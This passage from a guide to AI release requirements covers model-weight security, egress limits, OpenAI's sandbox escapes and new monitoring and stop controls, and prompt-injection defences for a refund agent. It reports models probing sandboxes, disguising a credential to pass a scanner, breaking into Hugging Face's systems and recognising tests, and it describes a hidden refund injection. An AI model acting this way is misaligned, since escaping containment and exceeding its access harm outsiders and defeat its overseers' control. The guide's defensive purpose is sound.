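OpenAI's list of required security practices for High models refers to "external and internal adversaries" without grading or excluding any. This sounds broader than Anthropic's standard but is harder to test. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, nobody could tell from the list whether OpenAI had failed to meet its requirement or had never intended to stop that attacker.

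| Framework | How it chooses the attacker | What the team still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Lists attackers in and out of scope | How to protect against employees with access to the weights |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Recommends a RAND level for each capability | Which controls reach that level |
| EU Code of Practice | Tells the developer to name its attackers in a Security Goal | How strong the attackers are |
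| OpenAI, High | Refers to external and internal adversaries | Which attackers the controls must actually stop |

### Matching controls to attackers

Once a team has named its attackers, it can ask how each one would reach the weights:

| Attacker | Likely route | Main controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside criminals | A stolen password or infected laptop | Physical security keys, managed devices, approved software only, encrypted storage | The criminals take over a server that is running the model |
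| Insiders | Their own access | Few people with access, two-person approval, time limits, logs | Two people work together, or the second approves without checking |
| Suppliers | A tampered program or chip, or a cloud provider's staff | Signed software, vetted suppliers, inspections, security terms in contracts | The fault is in a part that nobody knows how to inspect |
| State services | Any of these routes, as well as unknown software flaws and physical intrusion | Isolated hardware, strict staff vetting, shielded buildings, hardware limits on outbound data | The service recruits trusted staff or attacks the chips themselves |

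Encryption helps against someone who steals a drive or intercepts a transfer. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encrypting the files doesn't stop an attacker who controls the server. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to decrypt data only inside themselves and deny the rest of the computer access to it. They also want the chips to resist tampering, perhaps by erasing sensitive data. Commercial chips don't yet do all of this, and their makers generally don't claim protection against physical attacks.

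Device and identity rules deal with attacks that begin on an employee's laptop. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on company devices, which blocks less sophisticated malware. It also requires a physical key to log in, so a password that a criminal tricks an employee into revealing is not enough to log in.

Theft by insiders requires different controls because insiders can get access legitimately. An Anthropic employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. OpenAI's list is looser, with OpenAI saying only that access to models "may require additional approvals".

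Reducing the number of people with access may help even more. Suppose 200 employees can copy the weights, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing them or losing control of an account to a thief. The chance that at least one does is about 18% a year (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). With 20 employees, it falls to about 2%. RAND argues that this is practical because most work with a model doesn't require freely reading its weights. Staff can use an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the files.

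Suppliers are difficult because the developer can't watch them as closely as its own staff. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including several reviewers for code changes, protection against insiders, and approval before anyone deploys a model. The SL5 draft requires connections between buildings to use two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a hidden flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

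The team has to assume that some of these measures will fail against a state service. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only tested, signed code. Staff need the highest internal clearance to enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. If someone still breaks in, hardware limits how fast data can leave.

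### Working out an outbound limit

An outbound limit, or egress limit, caps how fast data can leave. Unlike a password, which can leave in a fraction of a second, the weights of a leading model may take up terabytes. A low enough limit therefore gives the developer time to notice the theft and stop it.

A thief could copy 2 terabytes of model weights in about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take about 231 days.

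To choose a limit, the developer needs to know how quickly it would detect the theft and how much it could afford to lose in the meantime:

highest safe rate = size of the weights × share it can afford to lose ÷ detection time

Suppose the developer expects to detect a theft within seven days and wants to lose less than 10% of the weights. Ten per cent of 2 terabytes is 200 gigabytes, and seven days is 604,800 seconds, so the cap is about 330 kilobytes a second. Faster detection would allow a much higher cap:

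| Time to detect the theft | Highest safe rate |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.3 megabytes a second |
| 7 days | 330 kilobytes a second |
| 30 days | 77 kilobytes a second |

The cap has to apply to all the exits combined. If each of a hundred servers had its own limit of 330 kilobytes a second, a thief who controlled all of them could take the weights in about 17 hours. The team should also calculate the cap from the smallest useful copy. If someone could compress the model to 500 gigabytes without much loss of ability, 200 gigabytes would be 40% of that copy.

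The 10% figure is also a judgement. An incomplete copy probably won't run properly, but a thief who came back might need to take only the rest. A developer that finds a partial theft should therefore reduce the limit or cut the connection.

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data with ASL-3 and called them preliminary. The limits weren't yet low enough to make theft very difficult for someone who had already broken in, though Anthropic expected to reach that point over time. In the meantime, the work made unusual transfers easier to spot, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

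### Why a low cap can't cover everything

Rinberg and colleagues note that the answers a model sends to customers often amount to hundreds of gigabytes a day. A cap of 330 kilobytes a second allows only about 28.5 gigabytes a day, so a service that normally sends 300 gigabytes would have to turn away more than 90% of its traffic. If the developer raised the cap to fit the service, 2 terabytes could leave in less than a week.

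An attacker who controls a server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, trusted server repeat the model's work and check whether the answers match. They estimate that this could slow hidden theft at least a hundredfold. The check is imperfect because uncompromised servers also sometimes produce slightly different answers.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a method that adds up weak signs of theft over many answers while limiting the chance of a false alarm. The method caught some simulated thefts quickly but missed some of the slowest. Missing a slow theft may be tolerable for the weights, which could be out of date by the time the thief had them all. It is less tolerable for an encryption key, which is so small that even a very slow leak could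 reveal it.

The SL5 draft avoids much of this problem because it is mainly for companies that use their best models internally to do AI research. Such a model might send out a short experiment plan instead of millions of answers, and the developer can remove its lengthy reasoning before anything leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls.

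A tight cap also slows legitimate transfers. Moving a 2-terabyte model to another building at 330 kilobytes a second would take about 70 days. Under the draft, staff would carry larger amounts of data on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

A developer can put a strict cap on the systems where it stores and studies the weights, and a higher cap with closer monitoring on its public service. But both hold the same weights, so a thief will prefer the public service if it is easier to attack. Releasing a model therefore weakens one of the best controls on theft. Whoever approves the release should check the security requirement against the systems that will serve customers, as well as those that hold the model during development.

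### Do developers choose attackers they can already stop?

One objection to letting developers choose which attackers they must defend against is that a company can promise to stop only those its existing defences already stop, and declare everyone else out of scope. It then meets its requirement immediately, but the requirement doesn't cover the attackers most likely to succeed.

Outside assessments give this objection some support. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* said in July 2025 that no company met SL3, two months after Anthropic announced protections against organised cybercrime groups. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most developers at SL2 or SL3 and argued that they need SL5. Companies keep many details of their security secret, so neither assessment is conclusive, and outsiders also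 have difficulty confirming the companies' own claims.

The best reply is that promising protection against the strongest states does not provide it. The forum post estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Thiergart and colleagues point out that secure buildings and chips need years of planning, and that a developer has to influence a chip while it is still being designed.

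Some controls may also require government help. Private employers can check references and monitor accounts, but the SL5 draft leaves open whether they can vet staff well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service's recruits. The draft suggests companies might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. The US government and its contractors can buy encryption equipment certified to a higher standard than the draft requires.

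Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that governments fund neglected research, such as ways to stop attackers from learning secrets from a chip's physical behaviour.

RAND says developers could build its proposed data centre today with proven technology, which weakens the claim that everyone has to wait. However, the building would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. A company could perhaps protect a finished model this way, but it couldn't run an ordinary public chatbot or a fast-moving research programme there.

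The reply is a convincing explanation of why developers don't have SL5, but a poor reason to leave state attackers out of the release decision, because a theft does the same damage whether or not the developer could have prevented it. If the threat model includes a state that would want the weights and could cause severe harm with them, that danger is part of the residual risk. The people who approve the release then have to accept it openly or restrict what the developer does with the model. The team can also write a requirement in stages, such as SL3 before release and SL4 by a stated date.

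Developers may still reach SL5 too late. The SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It designed the standard mainly for companies that are close to fully automating AI research, and Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its own automated research threshold.

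## Choosing safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model

A model can cause harm even if nobody steals it or asks it for anything dangerous. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that runs into a restriction may try to get around it. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developer's intentions, and a capable model can do this during an ordinary task.

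OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild case. OpenAI gave a model designed for very long tasks a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, whereas the benchmark's own instructions were to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox should have prevented public posting, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon closed the post, but several other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

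A more persistent model needs a stronger sandbox. If each escape attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a model that gives up after one attempt will almost always stay inside, but one that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting out (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A sandbox that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be inadequate for a more persistent model this year.

A model can take unauthorised actions as soon as it can run code or use tools, which developers let it do during training and testing. At that stage, staff may also give it access to internal messages, code and computer systems that customers never see. Filters on a public product don't protect any of these, so the requirements have to apply before launch.

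### The five claims in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI lets a team answer each pathway to harm with one or more of five claims about the model or the system around it:

| Claim | Main measures | Evidence that OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | None, because the model lacks the ability | Tests of whether it can carry out the harm without human direction |
| Value alignment | Training in human values; adjusting the model's internal processing to control deception | Red-teaming in invented situations; no significant failures in earlier use |
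| Instruction alignment | Training to follow instructions and rank conflicting ones; written rules that exclude harmful actions | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| System oversight | AI monitors, human approval, permanent logs, readable reasoning | Tests with deliberately hostile agents; response times |
| System architecture | Limits on internet access, credentials, files and stored memory | Red-teaming of the real controls and of weaker versions |

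The easiest claim to support is that the model can't do the harmful task alone, because this requires only tests and no safeguards. It is also the first claim to stop being true, since the ability to work alone is one of the main things customers want from an agent. A developer that relies on it therefore needs another claim ready for the next model.

Value alignment means that the model avoids harmful actions without being told to. Instruction alignment means that it follows instructions, including vague ones, and that those instructions rule out the harm. The GitHub post was a failure of instruction alignment, because the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Good values alone might not have prevented the post, since publishing a research result isn't obviously wrong. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks.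 It trained the long-running model to remember them better, which kept the model aligned for longer.

Both claims depend on how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends tracking how often models do this and setting limits that would block further progress if exceeded. Even so, a team should be reluctant to rely on either claim alone when the possible harm is severe.

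System oversight can work even when the model is misaligned, as long as someone notices and intervenes in time. One method is to require human approval for risky actions, but this quickly becomes tedious. An agent that takes 2,000 actions overnight and needs approval for one in 20 will leave 100 requests for a person to read in the morning.

Approving actions one at a time can also miss dangerous behaviour. In another of OpenAI's tests, the long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI responded with a monitor that assesses where the whole sequence of actions is leading. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model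 continue.

Red-teamers can test a monitor by training an agent to misbehave or by playing the part of a misbehaving agent themselves, since an ordinary agent may misbehave too rarely to give the monitor much to detect. Oversight also depends on reliable records. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work in training. If graders could penalise incriminating reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

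System architecture limits what the model can do, regardless of its values. An agent without a password for the payroll system can't easily change anyone's salary. OpenAI proposes checking such limits with "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to defeat an easier version of the security controls. If the model fails, the team has some reason to think the real controls will hold, and if it succeeds, the team is warned before it defeats the real ones.

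Restricting an agent's access can make it less useful. A team can deny internet access to a model that solves mathematics problems, but a model that books flights needs it. As the team grants more access, it has to rely more on alignment and oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models' hacking skills, relying mainly on architecture to contain them. The models ran in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but it failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. None of this was part of their assigned tasks.

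The models were operating with reduced safeguards because, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI had intended them to stay in the sandbox. Reducing safeguards for a capability test is reasonable in itself, but the sandbox then had to protect outsiders from a model with fewer restraints than the released product, so its isolation needed to be stronger than usual.

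A second layer of protection was also missing, because OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover the evaluation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a criterion applied at launch would not have covered it.

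Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the same technical report, dates the underlying behaviour to May and says OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. If OpenAI had treated the breach only as a security failure, it could have repaired the sandbox and left the next model just as likely to try to escape.

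A requirement to investigate every attempted escape, including failed ones, might have helped. A failed attempt shows that the barrier held that time, but it is also evidence against any claim that the model respects its limits.

### What OpenAI required afterwards

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. By 18 August it had set out stronger requirements for its research environments:

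- *Workload isolation*: code that a model writes must run in a stronger sandbox, as must other untrusted code and any software that a model's output could compromise.
- *Network isolation*: taking over one job or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
- *Continuous security testing*: OpenAI is building automated tests in which its own models simulate attacks on these boundaries.
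- *Monitoring*: OpenAI must watch all tool use by Astra and, in training and evaluation, by models at least as capable as Sol.

The network requirement is the clearest improvement on the July arrangement. It assumes that one barrier will fail, and testers can check it by giving themselves control of each service in turn. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent access privileges, so that fewer routes needed testing. It applied the strictest rules to work involving Astra or models built for cybersecurity, and many of those jobs were still on hold in August because their environments didn't meet the new standard.

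OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, said the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This saves effort on weak models but depends on judging the risk correctly, which OpenAI failed to do in July. The Sol rule would probably have covered the July prototype, which was comparable to Sol in scale, but a future prototype that looks weaker than it is could still go unmonitored. A safer rule would cover every new model that uses tools until tests show that it belongs in a lower category.

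Monitoring starts with probes on the model's activations, much like those Anthropic uses against jailbreaks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three further automated layers before people respond: a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. As with the misuse filters, most activity never reaches the more resource-intensive stages.

eWeek describes the monitoring cost, roughly 20% of the computing that OpenAI monitors, as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which overstates it. If the monitored models use 100 units of computing, the monitors use about 20 more, or a sixth of the total of 120. The share of a whole cluster would be smaller still if some of its chips were doing other work. It is nevertheless a large enough expense that researchers will want to exempt jobs they consider harmless, so exemptions should need approval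 from someone who doesn't benefit from the saving.

### How long an agent can keep going

Under the August rules, a dangerous agent could continue for about an hour after monitoring first detected its activity, because the rules allow 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for the responders. In the replay of the July attack, the alert came more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, so an hour would have been fast enough. But the long-running model needed only about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox and publish its results. For an agent that fast, the alerts most likely to be critical should probably pause the job before people investigate.

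Once someone decides to stop a job, they need a reliable way to do it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. Each research job gets an identification number, which the software running the model uses to check with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request, which engineers call "failing closed", so an agent can't escape the control by crashing Control Room.

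OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because researchers constantly write and change the code for individual jobs. A stop mechanism in that code would work only if every researcher included it correctly. Control Room cuts off the model, but a program the model has already started may keep running without further output from it. The sandbox still has to contain that program, and responders need a way to shut it down.

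### What the September breach revealed

The network breach of 20 September happened about a month after OpenAI announced the new requirements. The model gained limited internet access and used it to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese article on the company's later account.

The monitoring had worked, but the network requirement is harder to judge. Its wording covers an attacker who compromises a job or service. It doesn't explicitly cover an engineer who misconfigures a barrier, although the result for outsiders could be the same. OpenAI had also started implementing the requirements only in August. The breach could therefore mean that the requirement was too narrow, that OpenAI hadn't finished meeting it, or both.

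OpenAI had also kept some connections from its research environments to the outside world for measurements, logging and authentication. When it sent teams of its own AI agents to attack those environments, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that provided limited internet access, Business Standard reported. This is strong evidence that limited access wasn't safe. Even a connection that carries only logs can be vulnerable, because the program handling the logs can have flaws like any other.

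ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one. The word "easily" leaves some doubt, because a model that works for days can also try harder routes.

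OpenAI repaired the flaws it found, restarted training on 1 October and raised its standard for limiting an agent's access. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, the limit must now hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This standard is better than assuming an agent will respect the sandbox, because it treats the agent as the attacker. To make the standard testable, OpenAI would still need to say how long the attempts last and how capable the agents are. A sensible minimum would be agents at least as skilled as the model in training, with as much time as that model will have.

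The pause was also a useful safeguard. OpenAI could have repaired one misconfiguration in much less than 11 days, but a broader search found problems that the original breach hadn't exposed. The pause was expensive, and a developer with a launch date to meet might be tempted to fix only the known flaw. OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

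### How the layers change from training to release

OpenAI's most drastic new measure was to remove live internet access from frontier training. Its agents still use browsers and other software, but they browse an "offline world" of stored web pages and can communicate only with approved agents. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that OpenAI uses simulated internet environments.

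Training an agent on stored web pages instead of the live internet removes many of the ways it could harm outsiders during training. It also makes some violations easier to recognise, because any contact with the live internet is a violation. If the agent were allowed to browse, investigators would have to decide whether each visit was legitimate. However, the agent may learn less about websites that change or respond unpredictably, which is a drawback when customers want agents that can use such sites.

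Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but that the company hasn't said what those improvements would be. A stated condition, such as a set number of months without an escape under continuous attack, would make it harder to relax the restriction merely because training had become inconvenient.

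By November, OpenAI was describing four layers of protection for the whole life of a model: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. The balance between them changes as the model gets more access:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Stored web pages and approved tools | Sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers |
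| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, where staff allow it | Alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect to it | Protection against both misuse and misalignment at scale |

This arrangement makes sense because the model can be contained most strictly when it least needs outside access. But it makes the move to internal deployment risky. A model trained offline may first get access to the live internet when employees start using it, just as OpenAI begins to rely more on its alignment. Good behaviour on stored pages is only partial evidence of how the model will behave when its actions have real effects.

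Limiting access to a small, closely watched group of internal users can reduce that risk. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. When the model misbehaved, the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added the monitor for whole sequences of actions, and replayed earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It later restored limited access.

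One of the missed cases is more worrying than that rating suggests. The model tried, without a good reason, to connect to other employees' computing resources, and failed. The harm was small, but the attempt is evidence against the model's instruction alignment. A team that grades incidents only by their consequences could overlook this behaviour until an attempt succeeds.

### How Anthropic compares

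EdexLive reports that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, has disclosed similar incidents, in which Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites. According to The New Indian Express, Anthropic has also begun restricting internet access for its newest models. This may be weaker than OpenAI's complete ban on live access during training, depending on which connections remain and whether the restriction also covers testing and internal use. OpenAI's experience with its logging and authentication services suggests that Anthropic should test every remaining connection by attacking it before relying on the restriction.

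Under the companies' written obligations, Anthropic must publish its analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days, while OpenAI's staff must rule out a false alarm or pause the job within 30 minutes. A developer would benefit from having both deadlines, because the first helps outsiders learn about a risky model and the second helps staff stop one.

Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic published on time, but they can't check whether OpenAI's staff paused a job on time unless the company gives them access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

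## Requirements for a product built on another company's model

Most companies that launch an AI assistant or agent didn't train its model. They pay a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access, or download a model, and connect it to their own records and software. These companies, known as deployers, usually have release criteria meant to prevent ordinary business failures. The product must not show one customer's data to another, pay out money without approval, be unavailable for long, or break the law.

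The supplier's safeguards against misuse do little to meet these criteria. For example, a filter for questions about pathogens won't stop an email that asks for an undeserved refund. The deployer therefore has to write its own requirements, and it can use a method that US government agencies have long applied to ordinary computer systems. The agencies rate the impact of a failure, take a standard set of controls for that rating, and adapt the set to the system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* notes that many organisations already have staff and procedures for this work.

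### Rating, baseline and tailoring

Suppose an online shop wants an agent that reads customers' emails, answers questions and issues refunds. The team first considers three kinds of failure. A loss of confidentiality means someone sees data they shouldn't. A loss of integrity means someone changes data or triggers an action without permission. A loss of availability means the system stops working. Under the US federal standard, the impact of a failure is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

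The shop might rate confidentiality as moderate because the agent can read home addresses, and integrity as moderate because it can pay out money. It could rate availability as low if staff can answer the emails themselves for a day. Civilian agencies normally choose the baseline that matches the highest of the three ratings. By that rule, the shop would use the moderate baseline.

A baseline is a predefined set of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The moderate baseline includes least privilege, which limits each person or program to the access their job requires.

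The team then tailors the baseline. It fills in details the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to review access, drops controls that don't apply, and adds any others the system needs. DoD (2025), the US Defense Department's tailoring guide for AI systems, lets system owners deviate from the baseline if they record each deviation in the system's security plan. If a deviation leaves a risk uncovered, they must track that risk until they close it. The official who authorises the system can then see what the team left out.

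The rating measures how bad a failure would be, but not how easily someone could cause it. An ordinary refund form and a refund agent might both rate as moderate, even though a stranger can talk the agent, but not the form, into paying. The baseline therefore needs additions for AI.

### What the AI guides map

*SAFE-AI*, by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE (2025), starts from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It matches each threat to controls in SP 800-53, separately for the system's environment, its AI platform, the model and the data. It identifies 100 controls that AI may affect, describes the residual risk for each threat, and gives assessors questions to ask the system's owner.

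DoD's guide groups threats by stage of the system's life and takes its controls from CNSSI 1253, the US instruction for national security systems. It marks whether each control applies to the model or to the infrastructure that hosts it. But it gives only one general mitigation for the 23 threats it lists to a deployed system, which range from injection to physical access. The controls are in a separate list that doesn't link them to individual threats, so a team can use the list as a checklist but can't tell which controls are meant to stop injection.

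RAND's *Operate* goes in the other direction, from controls to threats. It has one table for AI in a company's internal products and another for external ones, and lists the threats that each control reduces. Most of the threats come from lists by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. RAND also ranks controls by a weighted sum of the threats they address. This ranking could mislead the shop, because in the table for external products, monitoring the model's interactions counters nine threats and restricting an application's privileges counters five, yet monitoring might reveal a wrongful refund only after the money has gone. RAND sensibly describes its ranking as a starting point.

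The more detailed of NIST's two current projects is a series of overlays, which are sets of controls that NIST has tailored to a particular kind of system. A draft (NIST, 2026) outlines how NIST matches the attacks in its classification of attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53, identifies which of those controls an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have, and tailors the controls to the use. For least privilege, the draft extends access limits to models and data pipelines as well as people.

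The overlays are designed for organisations that already have the moderate baseline in place, so a start-up that adopted only the controls in an overlay could miss basic protections. The outline covers only predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. NIST plans to publish the overlay for agents last and to finish the series in 2027.

That schedule may slip. NIST planned to release public drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records that the project was renamed in October, but the newest draft it listed was still the January outline. The shop can copy the method now and shouldn't wait for the agent overlay.

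The other NIST project describes results instead of controls. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile is for companies that buy AI as well as those that build it. NIST now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile* and reports under that title that it is still reviewing comments on the preliminary draft.

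| Guide | Starts from | Maps to | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kressel and colleagues | Attacks in MITRE's ATLAS | SP 800-53 controls for four parts of the system | Adding AI threats to an existing security plan |
| DoD | Threats at each stage of a system's life | CNSSI 1253 controls for the model or its infrastructure | Authorising a system and recording deviations |
| RAND | Controls at each stage | Threats listed by OWASP and others | Finding controls for a particular product |
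| NIST overlays | Attacks in NIST's classification | SP 800-53 controls, both inside and outside the moderate baseline | Tailoring, once the volumes appear |
| Megas and colleagues | Outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework | Priorities for three tasks | Agreeing goals with managers and suppliers |

The shop doesn't need all five. It could take the moderate baseline, use Kressel and colleagues' table to look for missing threats, and check RAND's table for controls on external products. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), the RAND guide that contains these tables, is not meant to replace compliance frameworks, so the shop would still have to check its legal duties separately.

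### Why prompt injection needs limits outside the model

The refund agent is open to prompt injection because it receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text. The shop can label the email as untrusted, and the supplier can train the model to give such text less authority, but the model has no fixed barrier between the instructions and the email. An email might claim in white text on a white background that a manager has approved a $2,000 refund. The model might act on this claim even though a person wouldn't see it.

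The guides can lead a team towards filters. Kressel and colleagues discuss prompt attacks under a heading about malicious code hidden in incoming data, where the main control is checking the input. They concede that attackers may exploit unknown flaws in a model even after careful checking. They return to injected instructions under unauthorised access, where they recommend least privilege. RAND's tables list input filters, monitoring and bug bounties among the controls against prompt injection. Limits on access appear under "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than it needs. A team that searched only for "prompt injection" could miss the controls that limit the damage.

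These limits matter most for a criterion such as "no unapproved payments". Training can make the model less likely to request a wrongful payment, but it can't guarantee that it never will. The shop can make its payment service reject every large refund that an employee hasn't approved, and not give the agent the credentials needed to approve one. The rule then holds even if the attacker completely controls what the model writes.

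Such a rule is also easier to test. The requirement could be that the payment service rejects all 1,000 large refund requests sent without approval. Testers can send the requests directly to the service, so they don't have to write emails that might trick the agent. The result still applies when the supplier updates the model, as long as the shop doesn't change the payment service or the agent's access to it.

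Relying on the model's own resistance to attacks is risky. In 2025, Anthropic tested a browser agent on 123 attack cases and reported the results in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% with them. Newer models may do better, but attackers can also improve. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

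Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, changed the system around the model. In their design, CaMeL, one model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a written policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. Seven percentage points is a significant loss, but many companies would accept it for an agent that handles money.

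The shop couldn't copy this design unchanged because its user may also be the attacker. It would have to write the program in advance, with fixed steps to find the order, check the return date and then propose a refund. Separating instructions from data doesn't make the data true, so a customer could still lie about a broken lamp, just as they could to a human refund clerk.

### Working out the refund agent's losses

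Suppose the agent reads 20,000 emails a day, 0.1% of them carry an injection that asks for a refund, and the model follows 2% of those. The number of wrongful refunds is:

20,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 365 = 146 a year

If 146 injections succeed in a year and each obtains a $2,000 refund, the shop loses $292,000. If the payment service requires an employee to approve any refund above $50, and employees catch the false claims, an attacker can obtain at most $50 from each successful injection. The annual loss then falls to at most 146 × $50 = $7,300.

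To reduce the loss this much through training alone, the supplier would have to cut the share of injections that the model follows from 2% to 0.05%. The shop can't do that itself, and it would have no assurance that the improvement would survive new attacks. The limit also helps when the original guesses are wrong:

| Emails with an injection | Injections the model follows | Wrongful refunds a year | Loss at $2,000 each | Loss at $50 each |
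|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 146 | $292,000 | $7,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 4 | $7,300 | About $180 |
| 0.1% | 11.2%, as in Anthropic's browser test | About 818 | $1,635,200 | $40,880 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,460 | $2,920,000 | $73,000 |

The $50 limit doesn't strictly meet the criterion of "no unapproved payments", because the agent still makes small ones. The shop should reword the criterion as "no unapproved refund above $50", and whoever approves the release should openly accept the remaining loss.

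Requiring approval for every refund would probably waste the shop's money. Suppose customers request 2,000 refunds a day, 300 of them above $50, and each review costs $1 in staff time. Reviewing the 300 large refunds costs $109,500 a year and prevents up to $284,700 in losses. Reviewing the other 1,700 would cost another $620,500 a year and prevent at most $7,300 in losses.

If the only limit is on each refund, an attacker could evade it by getting the agent to issue 40 refunds of $50, which add up to the same $2,000. The payment service should also limit the total for each order and each customer, refund only the original payment card, and never pay back more than the customer spent. These are ordinary rules for a shop, but the payment service has to enforce them because an injection could make the agent ignore them.

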